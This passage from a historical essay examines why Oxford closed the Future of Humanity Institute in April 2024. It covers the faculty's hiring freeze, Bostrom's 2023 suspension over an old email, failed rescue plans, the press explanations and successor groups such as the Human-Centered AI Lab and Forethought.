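Ough writes that FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. He gives no figures. Whether FHI was larger depends on how one counts Oxford's philosophers, many of whom also hold college posts. The claim about non-philosophers is less doubtful, since FHI had teams working on biosecurity and AI.

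The faculty and FHI also hired differently. Bostrom described the faculty's approach as finding someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them with another such person 40 years later. He was exaggerating, but a teaching department does need to fill predictable posts, whereas FHI wanted to start and drop lines of research quickly. They judged success differently too. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, and that FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". A philosophy department gained little by its own standards from work such as a pandemic forecast, but still had to handle the paperwork for it.

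This explanation fits the timing best, because the faculty had put up with FHI's habits for over a decade, and the trouble became acute within about two years of FHI's fastest expansion. The other explanations help show why neither side had much goodwill left by then.

### The Global Priorities Institute

The faculty had another institute with similar interests and the same main donor. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) studied how people can do the most good, including for future generations. It opened in January 2018 with £2m from Open Philanthropy and a promise of £2m from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. Open Philanthropy later gave another £2.4m towards its operating costs through both the university and a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation.

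GPI also managed to employ people from outside philosophy. Its job description *Senior Research Fellow in Economics* lists the Faculty of Philosophy as the department for a four-year post in economics research. GPI offered the post in partnership with the Department of Economics. That may be the important difference from FHI, whose researchers came from so many fields that no single partner could have vouched for them all.

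Ough presented the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) as having survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and suggested that it was "less zany" and "more academically legible" than FHI. Its long list of papers in philosophy and economics journals supports the claim about legibility. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, after seven and a half years, according to its *History of GPI*, which gives no reason. When Eva Vivalt had earlier announced her resignation as director for personal reasons, she wrote that funding was less free than before, but she did not predict a closure.

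GPI is therefore a poor example of how to last at Oxford, since FHI lasted more than twice as long. But its case suggests that the faculty did not object on principle to outside money, Open Philanthropy or researchers from other disciplines, since Vivalt also mentioned several recent hires in AI and psychology. The faculty's restrictions were probably aimed at FHI in particular. A grudge would explain that, but so would FHI's size and its record with the rules.

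### The school's part

None of these accounts gives the Oxford Martin School a role in the freeze. This is only weak evidence that it had none, because most of the witnesses were FHI staff whose quarrel was with the faculty, and university officials could have consulted the school without telling them. A better reason to doubt that the school was much involved is that its last grant for Bostrom's work had run out by the end of 2015 at the latest, and FHI's posts and accounts were in the faculty.

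The one hint of earlier trouble comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote in the discussion of Sandberg's history that he had "semi-rescued" FHI's relationships with both the school and the faculty, "at least temporarily". He joined in 2011 and stayed for about four years, so FHI had evidently strained its relations with the school while the school was still paying for Bostrom's research. He did not say what had gone wrong or connect it with the end of the school's funding or with anything that happened in 2020.

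## The end of staff contracts and the closure of April 2024

The short fixed-term contracts that had made the hiring freeze so damaging also made FHI easy to close. Closing a department of permanent staff usually means redundancies, but the faculty could empty FHI by not renewing contracts when they expired.

A three-year contract that began just before the hiring freeze of late 2020 would have ended in late 2023, when the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. By then, most people at FHI were probably on extensions or had joined through one of the occasional exceptions to the freeze. According to Ough, the senior researchers Anders Sandberg, Toby Ord and Eric Drexler all stayed to the end.

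### Bostrom's suspension

FHI spent much of 2023 without its director. On 9 January, Sandberg posted a document by Bostrom on Twitter called "Apology for an Old Email". In 1996, when he was 23, Bostrom had written to the mailing list of the Extropians, an online group of transhumanists, during a discussion about offensive ways of communicating. He wrote that black people were more stupid than white people, as an example of a blunt sentence that he liked and thought true. He then used a racial slur to show how most listeners would hear that sentence. Bostrom said he apologised within 24 hours.

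Émile Torres had found the email. Torres is a former supporter of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, and is now a critic of it. When Bostrom learned that Torres was likely to publish the email, he published it first.

In his apology, Bostrom wrote that he completely repudiated the email and that unequal access to education and healthcare was deeply unfair. He did not say whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, writing only that this was not his area of expertise. Torres and other critics took both the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. Some FHI staff also disapproved of the apology, and one alumnus told Ough that it was "insensitive".

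The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated him. During the suspension he could not contact his colleagues or do any FHI work. His staff asked for clarity about the institute, but the university reportedly refused to speak to them, saying this was a matter for the director. If that is right, nobody at FHI could negotiate with the university about its future for up to seven months. This may have hurt FHI more than the bad publicity did, although the account comes only from FHI's side.

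The investigation ended in Bostrom's favour. In August 2023 a representative of the university told him, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and said that the university considered his apology sincere. He returned to his official duties. Within about four months, the faculty had decided to let his staff's contracts lapse.

### Plans to save the institute

FHI's senior staff looked for a way out during these last years. Ough describes four ideas, though he does not date them:

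- Bostrom would keep charge of research and hand management to a chief executive.
- FHI would become part of one of Oxford's colleges.
- FHI would move to the Faculty of Physics.
- FHI would leave the university.

The first idea, a chief executive, would have dealt with the complaint in Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter that Bostrom was a bad delegator. It would not have changed the faculty's administrative control, since a chief executive would still have needed the faculty's approval for posts and grants. Even appointing one from outside would presumably have required an exception to the hiring freeze.

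Moving to a college or to Physics looked more promising, because FHI could have kept Oxford's name while leaving the Faculty of Philosophy. FHI held talks with Physics, but the move never happened, and FHI staff suspected that the philosophers had sabotaged it. Ough reports this suspicion but gives no evidence for it. Physics may well have had its own doubts about taking on an institute known for being difficult to deal with.

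Leaving Oxford was possible, as FHI's AI governance team had shown in 2021. But the remaining staff were reluctant to give up their connection with the university, partly because Oxford's name had helped FHI get a hearing for ideas that many academics found strange. They stayed, and soon lost the affiliation anyway.

### From non-renewal to closure

It is unclear how many people at FHI knew about the late 2023 decision when the faculty made it. Sandberg writes that the faculty "announced" that it would not renew the contracts, whereas FHI's closing statement uses the word "decided". Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, told Ough that he and his colleagues were "in this weird limbo for ages". In March 2024 a university IT worker interrupted him at his desk, told him that FHI was closing and said that he would have to give his computer back. Hammond was not surprised to find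 out this way, because it seemed typical of how the university was communicating by then.

These accounts are compatible if the faculty told Bostrom and the people whose contracts were ending, and others heard later. Alternatively, Hammond may have known about the contracts but not about the closure, which was a further step. With no renewals, FHI would have shrunk until the last contract ran out. Bostrom told Ough he had imagined that the faculty would "let us bleed out". Instead, the institute closed on a single day, 16 April 2024. Bostrom, who was working on a book in an Alpine chalet at the time, said that the end came as a relief.

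The staff had at least some warning of the closure. According to the Oxford Times, Sandberg published his history of the institute on 12 April, four days before it closed. The history gives 16 April as the closing date, so unless he added that later, the staff knew the exact date in advance.

Sandberg handed in his laptop and wrote in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that he had lost "a part of my extended mind". The university did not let the other organisations in Trajan House use FHI's empty room. Ord organised a pub trip that the staff came to call FHI's wake, and gave a eulogy saying that the institute's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. He also posted the closing statement on FHI's official website, so the statement is FHI's version of events.

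### What the university said

Oxford gave the press at least two short statements. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson said that the university had taken "the difficult decision" to close FHI, "a research centre in the Faculty of Philosophy", and thanked the research team for its contribution to the study of the future of humanity.

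The Oxford Times printed a cooler statement. In it, the university says that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and decided to close FHI after doing so. The statement omits the thanks to the team and does not mention the faculty, but it still recognises the institute's contribution and adds that researchers elsewhere in Oxford are likely to continue the work. Ough later received the same statement.

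Both statements are better evidence of who closed FHI than of why. In the Cherwell version, the university takes responsibility for the closure. In its statement, FHI blames the faculty for the freeze and the end of the contracts, but does not say who closed the institute. The Oxford Times reported that the faculty had shut FHI down, and a news report from that week, preserved on Longterm Wiki, said the closure appeared to result from the faculty's decisions. The most likely sequence is that the faculty chose not to renew the contracts, and the university then approved or ordered the closure of an institute that would soon have had no staff. How much the university's leaders were involved before that is unknown.

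Oxford's 2024 description of FHI as a centre in the faculty is accurate about administrative control. It doesn't mention the school, although Oxford had still publicly presented FHI as part of the school in 2015.

### The reason Bostrom was given

Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth", or administrative capacity, to manage FHI. He asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university said it had not. Ough writes that Oxford has not contradicted this account.

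The reason is second-hand, but Bostrom probably didn't invent something so mundane, and it agrees with Sandberg's complaint that the faculty had too few administrators to process FHI's hiring. However, it explains the 2020 freeze better than the 2024 closure, because FHI had shrunk a great deal in between and should have been less work to administer. It makes more sense for 2024 if the university was thinking about what would happen after the freeze, when FHI could hire again and would soon have produced as much paperwork as before. Even so, a shortage of administrators does not explain why the move to Physics failed, unless Physics had too few as well.

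Lack of money is a much weaker explanation, since much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant went unspent.

### Testing the press explanations

Much of the press coverage focused on FHI's controversial connections. Cherwell took its headline from Torres, who had called FHI's ideas "eugenics on steroids". The Guardian's headline, as Ough quotes it, described Bostrom as an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher". Both papers also brought up the scandals around effective altruism, a movement FHI staff had helped to found that tries to work out how to do the most good.

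Musk's involvement is the easiest explanation for the closure to rule out. His money reached FHI through a grant in 2015, which Oxford publicised at the time, and the university went on hosting the institute for almost nine years. Ough thinks that Musk's enthusiasm later became a risk to FHI's reputation, which is plausible, but nobody has connected Musk with any decision by the faculty.

The freeze began in 2020, about two years before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and more than two years before the email affair, so neither can have caused it. The collapse of FTX in late 2022 was the worst of the effective altruism scandals, and outsiders could easily associate FHI with Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the exchange. He had been planning to give huge sums to longtermist causes, and FHI staff were among those who travelled that summer between Oxford and the Bahamas, where he was based.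 FHI also shared Trajan House with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Both came before the decision of late 2023 and could have influenced it. By then the freeze had lasted three years, and the faculty had to choose between letting FHI recover and letting it end. At least one of the people involved had very probably thought about the previous winter's headlines. The university's denial that the email played a part deserves some weight, since its own investigation had cleared Bostrom. But having just cleared him, the university would have had good reason to deny it whether or not it was true.

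The scandals probably made FHI harder to save, but they probably did not cause its closure. Tanya Singh, who had kept much of its administration going, left before either scandal, and FHI had already lost its largest team by then. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism told Ough that the university had a "weird beef" with effective altruism that seemed to come from personal grudges. That hostility would predate the FTX scandal, but this is one person's impression.

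The people closest to FHI mostly blamed a clash of cultures. Bostrom told the Guardian, in a statement that the Oxford Times quoted, that "a pressure to conform" had built up and ended in "death by bureaucracy". Sandberg wrote in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* that FHI closed because it "did not fit in with the surrounding administrative culture". Both men had an interest in blaming Oxford's administration rather than FHI's reputation. Still, theirs is the only one of these explanations that covers the whole period from the freeze to the closure.

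### The school in 2024

The Oxford Martin School played no known part in these events. Neither Sandberg nor Ough mentions the school making decisions about FHI's contracts or closure, commenting publicly or offering to take FHI in. Ough's list of possible new homes for FHI includes the colleges and Physics but not the school.

This is not very surprising, because the school had stopped paying for Bostrom's work long before and so had no funding to withdraw. It was also poorly placed to rescue FHI, which needed a department that would let it hire, and a new grant would not have supplied one. The school could perhaps have spoken up for FHI in private or helped it find another department, but nobody has reported that it did.

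Relations had been friendly in public. When the Oxford Martin School (2018) reported Open Philanthropy's large gift, the school's director, Charles Godfray, said the FHI team had "gone from strength to strength" and that he looked forward to seeing this continue. None of the accounts of the closure quotes him.

The school's web page about FHI is no help either. In July 2026, more than two years after the closure, the page still carried the words "new donors continue to support its work" and described FHI's researchers in the present tense, as if FHI were still open. The page was almost certainly out of date, and it is not evidence that the school kept FHI going in any form.

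### What Oxford hosts now

The university had said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue FHI's line of work, and to some extent they have. In November 2024 Ough reported that Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, whose programme on the subject was the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In his 2025 book, Ough placed Ord at Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Ough does not say whether Ord had left the school or was working at both.

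The school's AI governance programme gave one of FHI's best-known researchers somewhere to continue working, but it is better seen as related work by a former funder than as a successor to FHI. AI governance was only one of FHI's subjects, and the team that worked on it had left Oxford three years before the closure, so the school could not have inherited it in 2024. There is also no sign that the school took over FHI's contracts or grants.

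The other candidate is the Human-Centered AI Lab, or HAI Lab, in the faculty itself. Daily Nous' *New "Human-Centered AI Lab" at Oxford* (2024) reported on 6 September that Philipp Koralus, an Oxford philosopher who studies human reasoning, would direct the lab. The Cosmos Institute, founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord, funded it. The Oxford Humanities Division's *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab* promised "a vibrant community for big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing.

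This sounded much like FHI, whose staff had long described their subject as "big-picture questions". Ough writes that "we can assume" Oxford designed the lab to replace FHI, but with entirely new staff and more deference to classical philosophy. The timing and the slogan lend this some support, but he cites no one at Oxford who said so. *Launch of new Human-Centered AI Lab*, the announcement by Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, does not mention FHI.

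The lab's work also differs from FHI's. The faculty described the lab's focus as a pipeline "from philosophy to code", like the established one from philosophy to law. Koralus and his colleagues want to turn philosophical ideas into open-source software and AI systems. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Philosophy to code* states that the lab aims to develop "the philosopher-builder", someone with exceptional technical skill who can also think systematically about the values behind a design. FHI did some technical work on AI safety, but that was never its main purpose.

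The lab also has a more conventional place in Oxford. Koralus had been at Oxford for 11 years, according to HAI Lab, and the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Philipp Koralus* places his lab within that institute, which announced it jointly with the faculty. The lab also advertises unpaid positions for research associates and affiliated students, who are not university employees and must find their own funding. Such associates create far less work for a faculty than 40 employees on short contracts, so the faculty could have been short of administrators when FHI closed and still have been able to open HAI Lab a few months later.

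HAI Lab is a new project whose subject overlaps with FHI's. The Global Priorities Institute, which had more in common with FHI's research on the long-term future, closed in 2025. Much of the work that FHI's last researchers continued has moved outside the university. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, and hoped that it could become "something akin to FHI" for northern Europe. Ord's colleagues at Forethought include Fin Moorhouse, another former FHI researcher, and Will MacAskill, who had worked at the Global Priorities Institute. Forethought is based in Oxford but is not affiliated with the university.
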